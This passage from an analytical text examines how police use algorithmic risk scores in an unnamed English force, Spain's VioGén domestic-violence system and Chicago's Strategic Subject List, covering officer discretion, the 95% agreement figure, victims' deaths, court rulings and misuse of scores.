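The reoffending values in this example are invented. A man with three burglaries has a harm total of 120 and a reoffending value of 0.6, so his score is 72. Another man, with a murder and four burglaries, has a harm total of 260 and a reoffending value of 0.3, so his score is 78. The convicted murderer ranks higher, although he is half as likely to reoffend, because his old offences still count in full. An officer needs to see both the harm total and the reoffending value to understand this, and the software showed them, along with a separate score for how recent the harm was.

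A single decision tree is much easier to follow than Durham's 509, and the force provided a spreadsheet explaining the method. Even so, the officers understood it only in general terms. They trusted the scores mainly because the results seemed plausible and they could open the case files behind them.

Officers began by filtering the list. A neighbourhood officer might look only at people in one area, or at those about to leave custody. One officer who supervised offenders preferred to sort by recency, to spot people whose offending was getting worse. So two officers could start with the same scores and end up with quite different lists.

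Officers usually recognised the names with the highest scores. When they didn't, they opened the files, and sometimes they rejected the score. A chief inspector described a woman who had appeared on a most-wanted list because she had been arrested in a murder inquiry, along with more than 20 other people. Police hadn't charged her, so the arrest shouldn't have counted, and officers took her off the list. Another officer said that the difference between recording someone as a suspect and as a witness was a single tick box.

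Checking could also make officers more worried. In one case, a neighbour reported a threat between two brothers, and the officers who attended apparently saw little cause for alarm. The software scored the incident very high, so a colleague looked at the history and concluded that the young man who had made the threat might well attack his brother with a knife. The force then put much stricter safeguards in place.

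Some dangers never appeared on the list. A detective chief inspector recalled a woman who received threats by post, then found dead animals left for her, and was later stabbed. The case escalated quickly, and the software had no earlier offending to count. A neighbourhood sergeant said that people who committed frequent minor drug-related offences in the town centre mattered a great deal to residents but scored too low to stand out.

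Marciniak concludes that officers kept their discretion and worked out risk together with the software. The examples support him, since they describe specific names that officers removed and dangers that they found elsewhere. But all seven came from a list of "power users", who had given the developers feedback or ranked high in the software's automatic records of use, and who probably open the files more often than their colleagues do. Marciniak says they aren't representative and recommends that researchers also observe meetings, rather than rely only on what officers say about themselves.

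His study is therefore good evidence that officers can question a score when the software shows them the information behind it, but we can infer little from it about how often they do. Questioning scores was harder for the council staff in Bristol because they didn't understand where their numbers came from and had to email colleagues to check a name.

### Why ignoring a score needed a reason

Officers were free to disagree with a score, but they couldn't easily ignore it. Marciniak calls the scores an "obligatory passage point", the sociologist Michel Callon's term for a step people have to go through to get what they want, even if they can choose what to do afterwards. An officer who wanted staff for a case had to take it to a meeting where senior officers, who often knew less about the people involved, used the scores as their reference point. The officer could argue for someone with a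 low score, but had to explain why the score was wrong or irrelevant.

This can be useful, since having to give a reason may make people look more carefully. The chief inspector gave the example of a high score that turned out to reflect only old offences. Officers could then record that they had looked at it and made a decision.

But officers had more to fear from ignoring a score than from following it. The same chief inspector worried that after an incident someone would point to the high score and ask, "It was there. Why didn't you do it?" Before the force had the software, an officer who missed a pattern in hundreds of records could reasonably say that nobody had time to read them all. That excuse was much weaker once a high score was on the screen.

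An officer who doubts a high score has a reason to follow it even when her own judgement is better. If she acts on it and the person was never going to offend, she wastes some time and makes an unwelcome visit, and probably nobody will ever know that the score was wrong. If she sets it aside and the person then stabs someone, an inquiry may ask why she ignored a warning. A low score creates a similar pressure to leave someone alone, because the officer can cite it afterwards.

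The small sample matters less for this finding because enthusiastic users had little reason to exaggerate a drawback of software they liked, and several of them were aware of this one. It's harder to guess how less enthusiastic colleagues felt. They may have followed the scores more closely to protect themselves, or they may seldom have opened the software.

Officers also couldn't ease the pressure by changing the score, because the software took its data straight from police records and they could only correct mistakes. Marciniak cites earlier studies in which probation staff, who entered the answers themselves, adjusted them until the result matched their own view.

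Officers responded to high scores in different ways. Detectives used them to decide which wanted people to arrest first, so a shoplifter with a violent history could move ahead of someone wanted for the same offence. Other officers tried to arrange housing or drug treatment, or asked a court for a criminal behaviour order, which can ban someone from part of a town. Breaking the order carries up to five years in prison. Marciniak worries that cuts to social services made arrests and court orders the easier choice. If he is right, officers who follow a score because they fear blame could do the person more harm than an unwelcome visit would.

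There were also more people with high scores than officers could manage. The chief inspector said that working with one person took three to six months, while new names reached the top of the list every week or two. With no policy on whom to drop, the chief inspector relied on "gut instinct" and tried to manage perhaps the top one or two. The people further down the list still had high scores on record, which someone could point to later.

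## Spain's VioGén system for gender violence

In Spain, police must carry out a list of protection measures for each risk level assigned to a victim of domestic abuse. In the unnamed English force, a high score put pressure on officers to act but didn't require specific measures.

Spanish police use the national VioGén system to assess the risk to women who report violence by a male partner or former partner, which Spanish law calls gender violence. The interior ministry launched it in July 2007. It covers all of Spain except Catalonia and the Basque Country, which have their own tools. According to the ministry's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), which contains the current protocol, police had by then made more than 7.1 million risk assessments and attended to over 831,500 women through the system.

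### From the complaint to the questionnaire

A 2024 New York Times investigation reconstructed the case of Lobna Hemid, whose husband beat her with part of a wooden shoe rack in their flat outside Madrid on 11 January 2022. She told police that he regularly punched and kicked her. An officer answered 35 yes-or-no questions about the couple, VioGén rated her risk as low, and the police accepted the rating. Hemid went home with no further protection, and her husband was released from custody the next day.

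A few days later she won a restraining order. Her family and friends say that her husband largely ignored it, moved to a flat less than 500 metres away and kept threatening her. Her brother-in-law asked her public lawyer for help, and says he was told that the police wouldn't do anything because her risk score was low. Seven weeks after the assessment, her husband stabbed her to death and then killed himself.

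The 35 questions make up a form called the VPR. The officer, never the victim, fills it in, and under the current protocol must complete a first version before the victim leaves the station. The police then have up to 72 hours to settle the final version. They should check the victim's account against sources such as witnesses, relatives and documents. Hemid's neighbours said that nobody had interviewed them. The police had not spoken to administrators at her children's school, who had seen signs of trouble. The police noted in a report that Hemid was tired and wanted to end the interview and go home.

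Officers exercise much of their judgement when they answer the form's questions. Two policewomen told researchers at the University of Valencia that almost every question requires the officer to evaluate something, such as whether a man's jealousy is exaggerated or whether he forced his partner to have sex (*Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España*, coordinated by Martínez Garay, 2025). An officer can therefore change the risk level without overriding it, by answering yes instead of no to a borderline question. Probation staff in the studies that Marciniak cites did much the same.

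The firm Eticas, which also examined Avon and Somerset's models, studied VioGén from the outside after the ministry failed to take up its offer of a free internal audit. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) draws on interviews with 31 women whom the police had assessed. More than 80% described problems with the questionnaire, including ambiguous questions and being interviewed while still in shock. Eticas found the women through a survivors' organisation that was its partner in the audit, so that figure may not hold for all women. One interviewee's experience shows how much can depend on which officer is on duty. She said that police in one city refused her complaint and told her to go back to her country. In another city, officers treated her well and VioGén rated her as high risk.

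### How the answers become a level

The software gives each answer a weight and compares the sum with fixed thresholds. Eticas reports that in VPR 4.0, an earlier version of the form, a total of up to 9.353 meant negligible risk ("no apreciado"), up to 21.886 low, up to 34.715 medium, up to 45.284 high, and anything above that extreme.

The developers built this version by following 3,907 women from late 2015 to the end of April 2016. They used 60% of the cases to set the weights and the rest to test them. They gave extra weight to 13 indicators they considered critical for spotting a risk of homicide, including death threats, extreme jealousy and the woman's stated intention to end the relationship. The ministry keeps the current weights secret, so an outsider can't tell how close a particular woman came to the next risk level.

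The developers aimed to set the thresholds so that few women at the lowest level would suffer another attack, most serious cases would be rated above medium, and the size of each group would match the resources available for protection. Matching the groups to resources may be unavoidable in a system with mandatory measures, but it means that a "low" rating depends partly on how much protection the police can provide.

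In 2021, 87% of the 69,469 active cases were rated negligible or low risk, and 12% were rated medium. Only 0.02%, or about 14 women, were rated at extreme risk. Eticas's table shows that the medium share grew from under 6% in 2015, although Eticas calls the distribution stable over time.

In 2019 the ministry added a separate scale for the risk of homicide. Martínez Garay explains that when this scale indicates a high risk, the software marks the case as one of "special relevance". If the ordinary score was negligible or low, the software also automatically raises it to medium or high.

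Officers reassess each case with a second form, the VPER, on which some answers can lower the total risk score. In an earlier version, the range for low risk was less than one point wide, so a single answer could move a woman's rating from negligible to medium, skipping low.

### What each level requires

The 2025 protocol makes the measures for each level mandatory and immediate. Each level also includes the measures of the levels below it. The table lists the main measures.

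| Level | For the woman | For the man | Next routine reassessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 24-hour contact numbers, safety advice, contact by phone or in person | Request to hand over any licensed weapons | Within 60 days if court measures are in force, otherwise 90 |
| Medium | Interview in person, occasional patrols near her home and work, escort to court if she may be in danger | Periodic checks that he is obeying court orders | Within 30 days |
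| High | Discussion of moving elsewhere if police haven't found him | Frequent random surveillance, request to prosecutors for an electronic tracking device | Within 7 days |
| Extreme | Permanent protection in person | Intensive monitoring of his movements | Within 72 hours |

Officers adapt these measures to the case and can add others, but they can't leave any out. If a station lacks the staff to carry them out, officers must tell their superiors and record the problem. When the police accept a risk level, they therefore also set the minimum response, which may be all that a woman gets. A Guardia Civil commander in Seville told The New York Times that about 20 new cases arrived there each day. A police union said that in some places one officer was responsible for more than 100 victims.

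The risk level also affects when protection ends. Police can generally close a case only when it is low and no criminal court measures are in force, but there are exceptions, such as when the man is in prison.

### Whether officers can change the level

Under the current protocol, officers who have noticed signs of danger that the form's indicators don't cover can raise the risk level after seeing the automatic result, but they can't lower it. This is close to the rule that Kent and colleagues recommend, except that it allows changes in only one direction.

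Spain's Interior Ministry says the officer makes the final decision, whether or not they agree with the system. It calls the form "semi-actuarial", meaning that professionals can modify the level the software produces, which they can't do with an actuarial tool. But officers can only raise VioGén's level, not lower it, so by the ministry's definitions the system is actuarial when an officer thinks the level is too high.

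The difference is justified because setting the level too low can lead to a woman's death, while setting it too high mostly wastes police time. Martínez Garay argues that the police can accept many false alarms because protecting women interferes very little with the rights of the men they have accused. But staff are limited, and an officer who is sure that a high rating is mistaken must keep providing the measures until a reassessment lowers it.

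It's harder to establish when this rule began. Eticas and Martínez Garay both report that officers could only raise the level under the previous protocol, which took effect on 13 March 2019 according to Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 5/2021* (2021). But in a case that appears to date from 2016, the algorithm rated a woman's risk as low and officers changed it to negligible, according to the legal scholar Del Pozo Pérez (2023). The case reached the Audiencia Nacional, a national court that hears claims against ministries. So the rule was in place by March 2019, but before then either the protocol allowed officers to lower a level or some officers did it anyway.

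### Where the 95% figure comes from

The best-known statistic about VioGén is that officers keep the automatically assigned risk level in 95% of cases. Eticas takes it from a 2014 work by Jorge Zurita Bayona. It isn't clear how he measured it, because Eticas doesn't say which years or how many cases the figure covers, or whether it includes reassessments as well as first assessments. Zurita Bayona also contributed to *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja*, a book on the system by three of its developers, González Álvarez, López Ossorio and Muñoz Rivas.

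Eticas also reports this finding in two ways that mean different things. It writes in one passage that the risk level stays the same in 95% of cases, and in another that 95% of officers choose not to change it. If every officer raised the level in one case out of twenty, it would stay the same in 95% of cases, but every officer would have changed some levels.

The New York Times published the same 95% figure in 2024 and attributed it to officials, who may have made a new count or repeated the old one. If the count was new, the rate had hardly changed in ten years, although the ministry had replaced the questionnaire in that time. The newspaper's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) presented the figure as its own finding, which makes the figure look better supported than it is. As of early December 2026, there seemed to be no newer public figure.

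Eticas concludes from the 95% figure that officers are "delegating their agency" to the system. It adds that officers reportedly relied on the automatic level even more when the pandemic increased their workload, but gives no numbers for this. A 2015 Spanish law requires oversight, including audits, of fully automated decisions by public bodies, but not of decisions in which a human takes part. Eticas argues that a system whose results people so rarely change should have to undergo independent audits too.

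The ministry says that officers make the decision and that their training prepares them to depart from the estimated risk level when the evidence requires it. Its guide for officers, the Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios' *Guía de procedimiento de la valoración policial del riesgo 2020* (2020), describes the estimate as an aid to professional decisions.

VioGén's agreement rate can't prove either side's case. It is even harder to interpret than most because, under the one-way rule, an officer who thinks the level is too high cannot lower it and so counts as agreeing. The rate also doesn't measure the judgement officers used in giving the 35 answers. But training officers to depart from the level doesn't show that they do so when they should. If they change only one level in twenty, the ministry ought to be able to publish how often those changes were right.

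### What happened to the women VioGén assessed

According to the interior ministry, about 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk reported further harm. The ratings at least rank these two groups correctly. But The New York Times, which published the rates, doesn't give a follow-up period or the rates for higher risk levels, and women don't report every attack.

By 2024, partners or former partners had killed at least 247 women whom the police had assessed with VioGén. That was about 0.03% of the 814,000 women who had reported gender violence since 2007. Over the same period, 990 women in Spain were killed this way, and most had never been known to the police.

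The ministry wouldn't release the risk levels of the 247 women, so the newspaper went through reports that a judicial agency had published almost every year from 2010 to 2022. These gave risk levels for 98 of the women who died. VioGén had rated 55 of them, or 56%, as negligible or low risk. The ministry objected that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment, and that in others the killer was a different partner from the one the police had assessed.

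Between 2015 and 2021, women at these two levels made up 87% to 94% of active cases. If the levels were unrelated to danger, roughly nine in ten of the women killed should have come from this group, rather than 56%. The comparison is rough, because the deaths cover a longer period and police change the levels as they reassess cases, but it suggests that women at medium risk or above were in greater danger. A police force that concentrates on those women will still miss more than half of the women who are later killed.

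Martínez Garay thinks critics should be careful with the homicide figures, because killings are so rare that any tool sensitive enough to predict most of them will also raise a great many false alarms, and no tool will prevent them all.

The evidence on repeat violence in general is better. In a 2016 study co-written by VioGén's developers, 20 of 407 women reported a new offence within three months. The form had rated 17 of the 20 above negligible, so recall was 85%. It had also rated 179 women who reported nothing new above negligible, so precision was about 9%. These figures count a "low" rating as a warning, although it brings little protection. With only 20 repeat cases, two or three different outcomes would have changed the recall noticeably.

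Overall, Martínez Garay judges that VioGén is good at identifying women at low risk but weaker at the top of the scale, where many high ratings aren't followed by violence. Police protection may have prevented violence in some of those cases. She also found signs that the system protects women born outside Spain less well, but says the data are too incomplete for a firm conclusion.

The ministry's strongest evidence is that repeat attacks have fallen from 40% of gender violence cases to about 15% since 2007. Juan José López Ossorio, a psychologist who helped create VioGén and works for the ministry, believes there would be more killings without it. Martínez Garay finds the ministry's claims consistent with the data she could obtain. But Spain introduced the system across most of the country without a comparison group, so the fall could also reflect other measures under its 2004 law on gender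 violence, or changes in which women go to the police.

These figures don't show what officers would have decided without the software. If officers on their own would have rated 70 of the 98 women as negligible or low risk, VioGén improved on their judgement, even though it got 55 wrong. If they would have rated only 40 that way, it made things worse. Durham recorded what its sergeants thought before they saw the software's result, but nobody did this with VioGén. Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher who studies how AI affects human decisions, recommends asking people for their decision first.

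Officers working without the tool may not judge risk well, since English officers predicted repeat abuse poorly. Antonio Pueyo, a psychologist who worked on VioGén, gives the example of a young, inexperienced officer who sees a woman late at night after an attack. That officer might well miss a danger that the form's questions would reveal. But the form can't make up for a bad interview. A woman called Luz told The New York Times that police repeatedly rated her as low risk because she was too afraid and ashamed to tell them everything. After she worked with a specialist lawyer, her rating rose to extreme and she received round-the-clock protection.

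### How the level reaches a judge

VioGén generates a report for the judge and the prosecutor, which the police include in the case file. The report marks each indicator as yes, no or unknown and gives the resulting risk level. In a case of special relevance, the software adds a notice that the violence could become lethal and recommends a further assessment through the court. Since 2020, forensic staff have also been able to use the form when a judge asks them for a more thorough assessment.

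Later reassessments go to the judge only if the risk level has risen. A judge reviewing the file may therefore see an old high rating without learning that it has since fallen.

Judges can consider the risk level when deciding on a restraining order or pretrial detention. Martínez Garay's team found very few published rulings that mentioned VioGén, and concluded from their inquiries that judges don't seem to treat it as decisive. She warns that this could change. A high level may justify extra patrols, but it would be weak grounds for detaining the accused man, because most high ratings are false alarms.

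A low risk level can also weaken a victim's case in court. In 2016 Stefany González Escarraman, who was 26 and lived near Seville, told police that her husband had punched her in the face and choked her. They interviewed her for about five hours and recorded her risk as negligible. The next day she went to court with a swollen black eye to ask for a restraining order. The New York Times reports that the judge refused, citing the VioGén score and her husband's lack of a criminal record. About a month later, her husband stabbed her to death in front of their children.

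### The judgment of 30 September 2020

Escarraman's family won a case against the state in 2020. Del Pozo Pérez describes what is almost certainly the same case. The Audiencia Nacional ruled on 30 September 2020 that the interior ministry was liable because the Guardia Civil had not adequately protected a woman who had reported her husband and asked for a protection order.

The two accounts differ on who chose the negligible rating. The New York Times attributes it to VioGén. According to Del Pozo Pérez, VioGén gave a low rating and the officers lowered it to negligible without further inquiries. She discusses the judgment itself, so her version is probably more reliable on this point. The newspaper may have reported the final recorded level without knowing that officers had changed it.

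If so, the officers overrode VioGén and made the assessment worse, and the judge then cited the level they had chosen as VioGén's score. A judge is supposed to check the police independently, but this one relied partly on the police's own mistake, which looked more objective because it came from a computer system.

The software's rating of "low" also greatly understated the danger to a woman whose husband had just choked her, and it would have brought her only slightly more attention than a rating of "negligible".

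The judgment meant that the ministry could not meet the state's duty to protect her just by running an assessment. Officers also had to investigate the danger properly, and the state was liable when they didn't. Del Pozo Pérez presents later changes to police procedure as partly a response to the ruling.

It is less clear how the court would treat a case like Hemid's, in which officers accepted a low rating that turned out to be wrong. The officers in the 2020 case were easy to criticise because they had lowered a warning without investigating. An officer who accepts the level has done what colleagues do 95% of the time. Hemid's family would probably have to show that the police answered the questions badly or failed to speak to obvious witnesses. The ruling therefore gave officers a strong reason not to lower a level, but perhaps a weaker one to question a level that was too low.

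### What VioGén-2 changed

The ministry's new protocol and an updated system, VioGén-2, came into force on 30 June 2025. Officials described the changes as a long-planned update. By then the system was under more strain, with over 100,000 active cases in November 2024, about 85% of them at the two lowest risk levels.

The most visible change is the removal of the "negligible" risk level. The ministry acknowledged that the name was sometimes misleading, since some women at that level later suffered serious attacks. The system now rates every woman's risk as low, medium, high or extreme.

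This change does less for some women than the new label suggests. The old intervals for reassessment were 90 days at negligible risk and 60 days at low risk, according to Martinez, Garcia and colleagues. The interval at low risk now depends on whether court measures are in force. A woman who would once have been rated negligible, but who has a restraining order, must now be reassessed within 60 days instead of 90. A woman at low risk without court measures may now wait 90 days instead of 60.

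The rules on the first reassessment could matter more. If a woman at low risk obtains court measures, the police must now reassess her within 15 days of the original assessment. Hemid obtained a restraining order within days, so under this rule the police would have reassessed her about five weeks before her death and might have learned that her husband was ignoring the order.

The police must also tell each woman her risk level, the main reasons for it and the dangers she faces, and record that they have done so. About a third of the women Eticas interviewed hadn't known their level. A woman who knows her level can object that the officer left something out, and she may be the only person able to notice.

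Other changes slow down the withdrawal of protection. In most cases of special relevance, police must wait at least seven days before the first reassessment, because the ministry wants to avoid a sudden drop in the rating during a critical period. They must also supervise certain complex cases for at least three months before closing them. These rules limit the effect of the software's results, which may protect women more reliably than depending on busy officers to disagree with those results.

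VioGén-2 doesn't use machine learning, and its thresholds don't change as it operates. In 2024 officials were exploring AI that could draw on more sources of data. Victoria Rosell, a judge and former government delegate on gender violence, wants the system to include information from health services and schools. Hemid's case supports including information from schools. But many women might not want thousands of officials to have access to their medical history.

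Under the protocol, officers use the software in much the same way as before. They still see the automatic level before they consider changing it, and they can't lower it. As of early December 2026, no evaluation of VioGén-2 seemed to be public, so it was too early to say whether fewer women were suffering repeat attacks or officers were raising levels more often.

### The Basque EPV-R

The Basque police use a different tool, a scale of 20 weighted items called the EPV-R. It estimates the risk of severe violence against a partner, whereas VioGén's main score covers any new gender violence, including threats and breaches of court orders. As with VioGén, a judge may receive the result when deciding whether to protect the woman or restrict the man.

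The developers of the EPV-R, the Basque risk scale, published its items and their weights, so a lawyer can recalculate a score and see which answers mattered most. In a VioGén case, a lawyer can see the answers but not how much each one counted. The Basque score is therefore easier to challenge in court, although the lawyer would still need other evidence to show that an officer had ticked the wrong box.

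## Chicago's list of people at risk of shootings

The Chicago Police Department said its Strategic Subject List, often called the "heat list", would identify people likely to be involved in a shooting, as victim or offender, so that officers and social services could reach them beforehand. In March 2013 police commanders received a list of 426 names and had to decide for themselves what to do about them, whereas Spanish police must carry out fixed measures for each VioGén risk level. The department used successive versions of the list until 2019.

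### A forecast of who would be killed

The Illinois Institute of Technology built the first version of the model, which used arrest networks to estimate only how likely someone with an arrest record was to become a homicide victim. A person had a first-degree link if police had arrested him together with someone who later became a homicide victim, and a second-degree link if they had arrested him with someone who had in turn been arrested with a later victim. The model counted both kinds of link over the past five years, gave recent ones more weight, and converted the result into a multiple of the general public's risk. For people with many links, the multiple ran into the thousands and was too unstable to trust, so the developers capped it at "500+".

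Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) evaluated the pilot for RAND, an American research organisation, in *Predictions put into practice*. They report that headquarters staff reviewed the scores before commanders saw any names. The plan was to list the 20 highest scorers in each of 22 districts, plus everyone who scored 500 or more. But staff also used police intelligence to choose names, and they left out some of the highest scorers.

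Three of the 426 people listed became homicide victims in the following year. That was roughly 233 times the rate among residents without a criminal record, but still only about 0.7%. Chicago had 405 homicides that year, and more than 99% of the victims were not on the list. Only about one in six victims had any of the links the model counted, so no list based on those links could have included most victims.

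### What commanders told their officers

The department called the people on the list "persons of interest", a phrase that police often use for possible suspects. Headquarters encouraged commanders to use the department's existing gang programmes where they could, but otherwise let them decide how to respond. Saunders and colleagues held 43 interviews with commanders or their deputies, covering every district. In seven districts, commanders had assigned officers to contact listed people, usually at home. In ten, officers had the names and were to make contact if they noticed someone on the list, especially someone acting suspiciously. The other five did some of both.

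Only one district ran anything like the outreach the department described in public. Its commander or a colleague went with someone from a non-profit that coordinated services for former offenders to warn people on the list, or their families, about the danger. Fewer than 5% of the people on the list lived in that district.

Robert McDaniel, aged 22, was one of the first people the police visited. According to Knight Science Journalism, a programme at MIT, a commander arrived with a folder on him and warned him that he could be killed, as his best friend had been. McDaniel had several arrests but only one minor conviction.

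Most commanders could safely ignore the list, unlike the officers in the unnamed English force who feared having to justify ignoring a high score. Commanders were supposed to answer for their use of it at COMPSTAT, the regular meetings where senior officers question them about crime in their districts. The researchers watched 48 presentations, and the list didn't come up in more than two-thirds of them. Senior officers gave guidance in fewer than one in five. Some of this guidance was about detaining listed people for longer instead of arresting them for minor offences, and nobody at the meetings seemed to follow it up.

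Police also couldn't tell from a score how to respond. The first version didn't distinguish a man in danger because of his friends, who may need help moving away, from a man planning a shooting, who needs a different kind of attention. National Academies slides on the evaluation call the models "operationally unsuitable" partly for this reason, and say that the spreadsheet of names never changed during the year.

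### What happened to the people on the list

The department wouldn't let the researchers choose at random who went on the list, so they compared the 426 people on it with 17,754 others who had at least one link to a homicide victim. They gave the most weight to those whose records and scores were most like the listed group's. After this weighting, the comparison group gave about as much information as 273 equally weighted people. The ranges in the table are based on the study's standard errors.

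| Outcome within a year | Estimated ratio, listed to similar unlisted people | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Victim of a shooting | 0.80 | 0.4 to 1.7 |
| Victim of a murder | 1.04 | 0.3 to 3.9 |
| Arrest for murder | 1.57 | 0.6 to 3.9 |
| Arrest for a shooting | 2.88 | 1.2 to 6.7 |

The study found no sign that the list protected anyone, but its estimates are so imprecise that it could have missed a substantial benefit or harm. The city's homicide figures don't support the department's case either. Monthly homicides fell by about four after the list came out, but the study found a similar or larger fall when it tested each of the previous six months as the release date.

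The only clear difference was in arrests for shootings, and it is based on nine people from the list and five from the matched group. If the groups are the same size, that is a ratio of 1.8, so the published figure of 2.88 depends heavily on further statistical adjustment.

### Why the arrests might have risen

One explanation, which police gave the researchers, is that officers looked at the people on the list as possible suspects after a shooting. Morris (2016), in *Predictive Policing Did Nothing to Prevent Violence in Chicago*, reported this as the study's finding and wrote that the list had only helped police target people for arrest after a crime. Saunders and colleagues wrote more cautiously that some officers "may have used the list as leads". They didn't report how detectives had come to suspect any of the nine.

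Listed people's arrest histories can't explain much of their shooting arrests, since they averaged 19 earlier arrests and the weighted comparison group averaged 18. Officers recorded more contact with listed people after the list came out, but that didn't account for the shooting arrests either. If officers were simply watching these people more closely, one would also expect more arrests overall, and there was no clear rise.

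The choice of comparison group is a bigger problem. Headquarters staff had used police intelligence when deciding whom to list, and the researchers had no measure of what that intelligence contained. If informants had connected a man with shootings, staff would have had a reason to list him and detectives a reason to arrest him, even if they never opened the list. Weighting by criminal record can't remove this difference between the people listed and the comparison group.

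The list may also have provoked shootings. The researchers found no evidence of this but couldn't rule it out. Techdirt's *How Predictive Policing Got A Chicago Man Shot Twice*, drawing on an investigation by The Verge, blames the list for later attacks on McDaniel. One man's history can't establish a general effect, but it is a reminder that a police visit can endanger the person visited.

Officers probably used the list to look for suspects, since the department said so and had little reason to invent it. It is far less certain how much this increased arrests. This use was not necessarily bad for justice, because the police may have caught people who had shot someone. But the study counted arrests rather than convictions, and the first version of the list did not estimate who would shoot anyone. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* treats predicting victims and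 identifying the culprits of past crimes as separate tasks, but Chicago's officers apparently used a tool built to predict victims to look for culprits.

### The department's reply

The Chicago Police Department objected in *CPD Welcomes the Opportunity to Comment on Recently Published RAND Review* (2016) that RAND had studied only the earliest months of the programme and an obsolete model. The department was already using Version 5, which it described as more than three times as accurate. Warning visits, which it called Custom Notifications, now took place in every district, and commanders had to account for them at COMPSTAT. The department accepted that the study hadn't shown the visits to work, but said this finding wasn't an assessment of the model.

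The department was right about the model, which the researchers had expressly declined to evaluate. Its defence of the visits is harder to understand, because hardly anyone on the list had received one. The pilot mostly tested the effect of giving commanders names and little else. John Hollywood, one of the researchers, told ABC7 Chicago that nobody should be surprised if handing out a list of supposedly high-risk people achieves little.

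The claim about accuracy is hard to check. The developers reported that 29% of the 400 people ranked highest by a later version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. That would be a great improvement on the pilot's homicide figure, but it covers more kinds of violence and a longer period. The department also cited "repeated quantitative evaluations". The city's independent inspector general later found that neither the department nor RAND had evaluated Versions 2 to 5, so the evaluations cited were presumably the developers' own.

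### From 426 people to almost 400,000

Later versions of the list predicted involvement in a shooting, as victim or offender, over the next 18 months. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020), everyone the police had arrested in the previous four years got a score, even if the arrest was for a minor, non-violent offence. By July 2018, 399,412 people had scores. Someone who had survived a shooting but had never been arrested got no score, because the police had no unique number for people who were only victims.

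Version 5 used age at latest arrest, times shot or assaulted, arrests for violence, weapons and drugs, gang affiliation, and whether the person's involvement in crime was increasing. The department stressed that the model didn't use race or neighbourhood. Even so, Chicago magazine calculated in 2017 that 56% of the city's black men aged 20 to 29 had a score, which shows how closely the list followed the pattern of arrests. A score could be low, so having one didn't necessarily mean being rated as dangerous.

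A person's associates also still affected the score. View From the Ground's *Chicago's Criminal Justice Playbook* summarises a local newspaper's account of a young man who had the maximum score of 500 with no arrest for violence or gun possession. A second step in the calculation had adjusted his score for the records of people he was connected with. An officer who saw only the published factors couldn't have worked out why he was on the list.

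### Outreach and prosecution

In August 2017 a police spokesman told Chicago magazine that the list "is not used for enforcement". A department general order that took effect in January 2016, published by ACLU of Illinois (2025) among its court exhibits, contradicts this. It includes "Strategic Subject List Membership" among ten criteria by which district commanders would normally select people for a programme of tougher prosecution. By then, being on the list hardly singled anyone out, because the model scored practically everyone with a recent arrest.

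Another of the ten criteria is having been the victim of a shooting. Being shot also raised a person's score, so a commander who applied both criteria would have counted the same injury twice as a reason to prosecute that person more harshly. The Inspector General's office couldn't say how often commanders used the list this way.

Outreach was also tied to punishment. At a Custom Notification, police, community members and service workers told people that they were in danger and offered help. But under the department's rules, someone who had received a notification could face harsher charges if police arrested them again. A visit prompted by the model's prediction that someone might be shot could therefore leave that person worse off in court.

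Chicago magazine's figures don't quite support its suggestion that police arrested more people on the list than they approached with offers of help. In 2016 the police completed 558 notifications, though only 26 people attended a meeting where officers and social workers offered support. The magazine compares this with the 280 people with scores whom police arrested in four gang raids. Since any recent arrest produced a score, most people arrested in a gang raid would have had one even if nobody had consulted the list. The written prosecution policy is much better evidence than the raids that the list was used for enforcement.

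Miles Wernick, who led the team that designed the model, told the magazine that nobody should ever use it "to arrest people, harass people, or take any sort of punitive actions", but he had no way to enforce this.

### How the scores spread

The Inspector General's office found that all sworn officers could see the scores, whatever their job, and that the department didn't monitor how they used them. From March 2015, officers also wrote scores into arrest reports, where other agencies with access could read them. The county sheriff had received the scores under a 2015 agreement, prosecutors sometimes got them with case records, and the mayor's office was sometimes told by email whether the victim or offender in a shooting had a score. Senior technical staff nevertheless told the Inspector General's office that no outside agency had the scores. Staff at the outside agencies said nobody had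 told them how to use the scores.

People inside the department were confused as well. The only training material for commanders described Version 3 and was out of date by Version 5. One district commander thought that about 95% of people with scores were gang members or associates, and an intelligence officer thought all of them were. The department had confirmed gang membership for 16% of them. Several senior officers believed that the model existed only to guide Custom Notifications, although the written orders also covered prosecution.

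A prosecutor who reads "SSL score 480" in an arrest report, and shares that commander's belief, may take it as evidence that the defendant is a gang member. The score might instead reflect that he is 19 and has been shot twice. No policy approved inferring gang membership from the score, and no record would show that the prosecutor had done so. The usual check on advisory tools, counting how often officials override them, wouldn't have helped, because the score came with no recommendation to override. A person would still have made every decision, and the department could truthfully have called the tool advisory.

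A written list of permitted uses would have given supervisors rules to enforce and outsiders rules to challenge. Clear instructions wouldn't have prevented every misuse, and the prosecution rule shows that a department can write a bad use into its instructions. Bryan, in *CPD's 'Heat List' Should Be More Transparent, Police Researcher Says*, reports a similar point from Andrew Papachristos, whose research inspired the first version. Papachristos said nobody could know what was working until the department disclosed how people got on the list and what it did with the information.

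### The end of the programme

The department shut the programme down on 1 November 2019, a month after its federal funding ran out. It had received $3.8 million in grants to develop the models but had made no plan for running them afterwards. When it told the Inspector General's office in August that it intended to stop, it still didn't have a copy of the algorithm, which the university team held. The lack of funding and the dependence on outside experts probably contributed more to the shutdown than the RAND study, which had come out three years earlier.

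The department didn't update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, when it replaced them with a new model that sorted people into risk tiers. During that time, people who stayed out of trouble kept their old scores, and people arrested for the first time didn't get one. The models also counted every arrest as an offence the person had committed, even if a court had acquitted them.

The Inspector General's office advised the department to delete the scores from its databases, tell its own staff that the programme had ended, make sure outside agencies could no longer see the scores, and remove the models from its orders. The department seems not to have taken the last step for years. A copy of the gang violence order marked as current in June 2024 still described the replacement model, and its ten criteria for tougher prosecution included the dashboard that displayed the model's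 results. A commander who relied on the order would not have learned that the department had abandoned the model, though the order doesn't show that anyone was using old scores.

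## US Border Patrol vehicle flags and roadside stops

Chicago's officers could see a score but had no clear instructions for using it, whereas local police who stop cars for the US Border Patrol can get a request to stop a particular vehicle with little idea why it was chosen.

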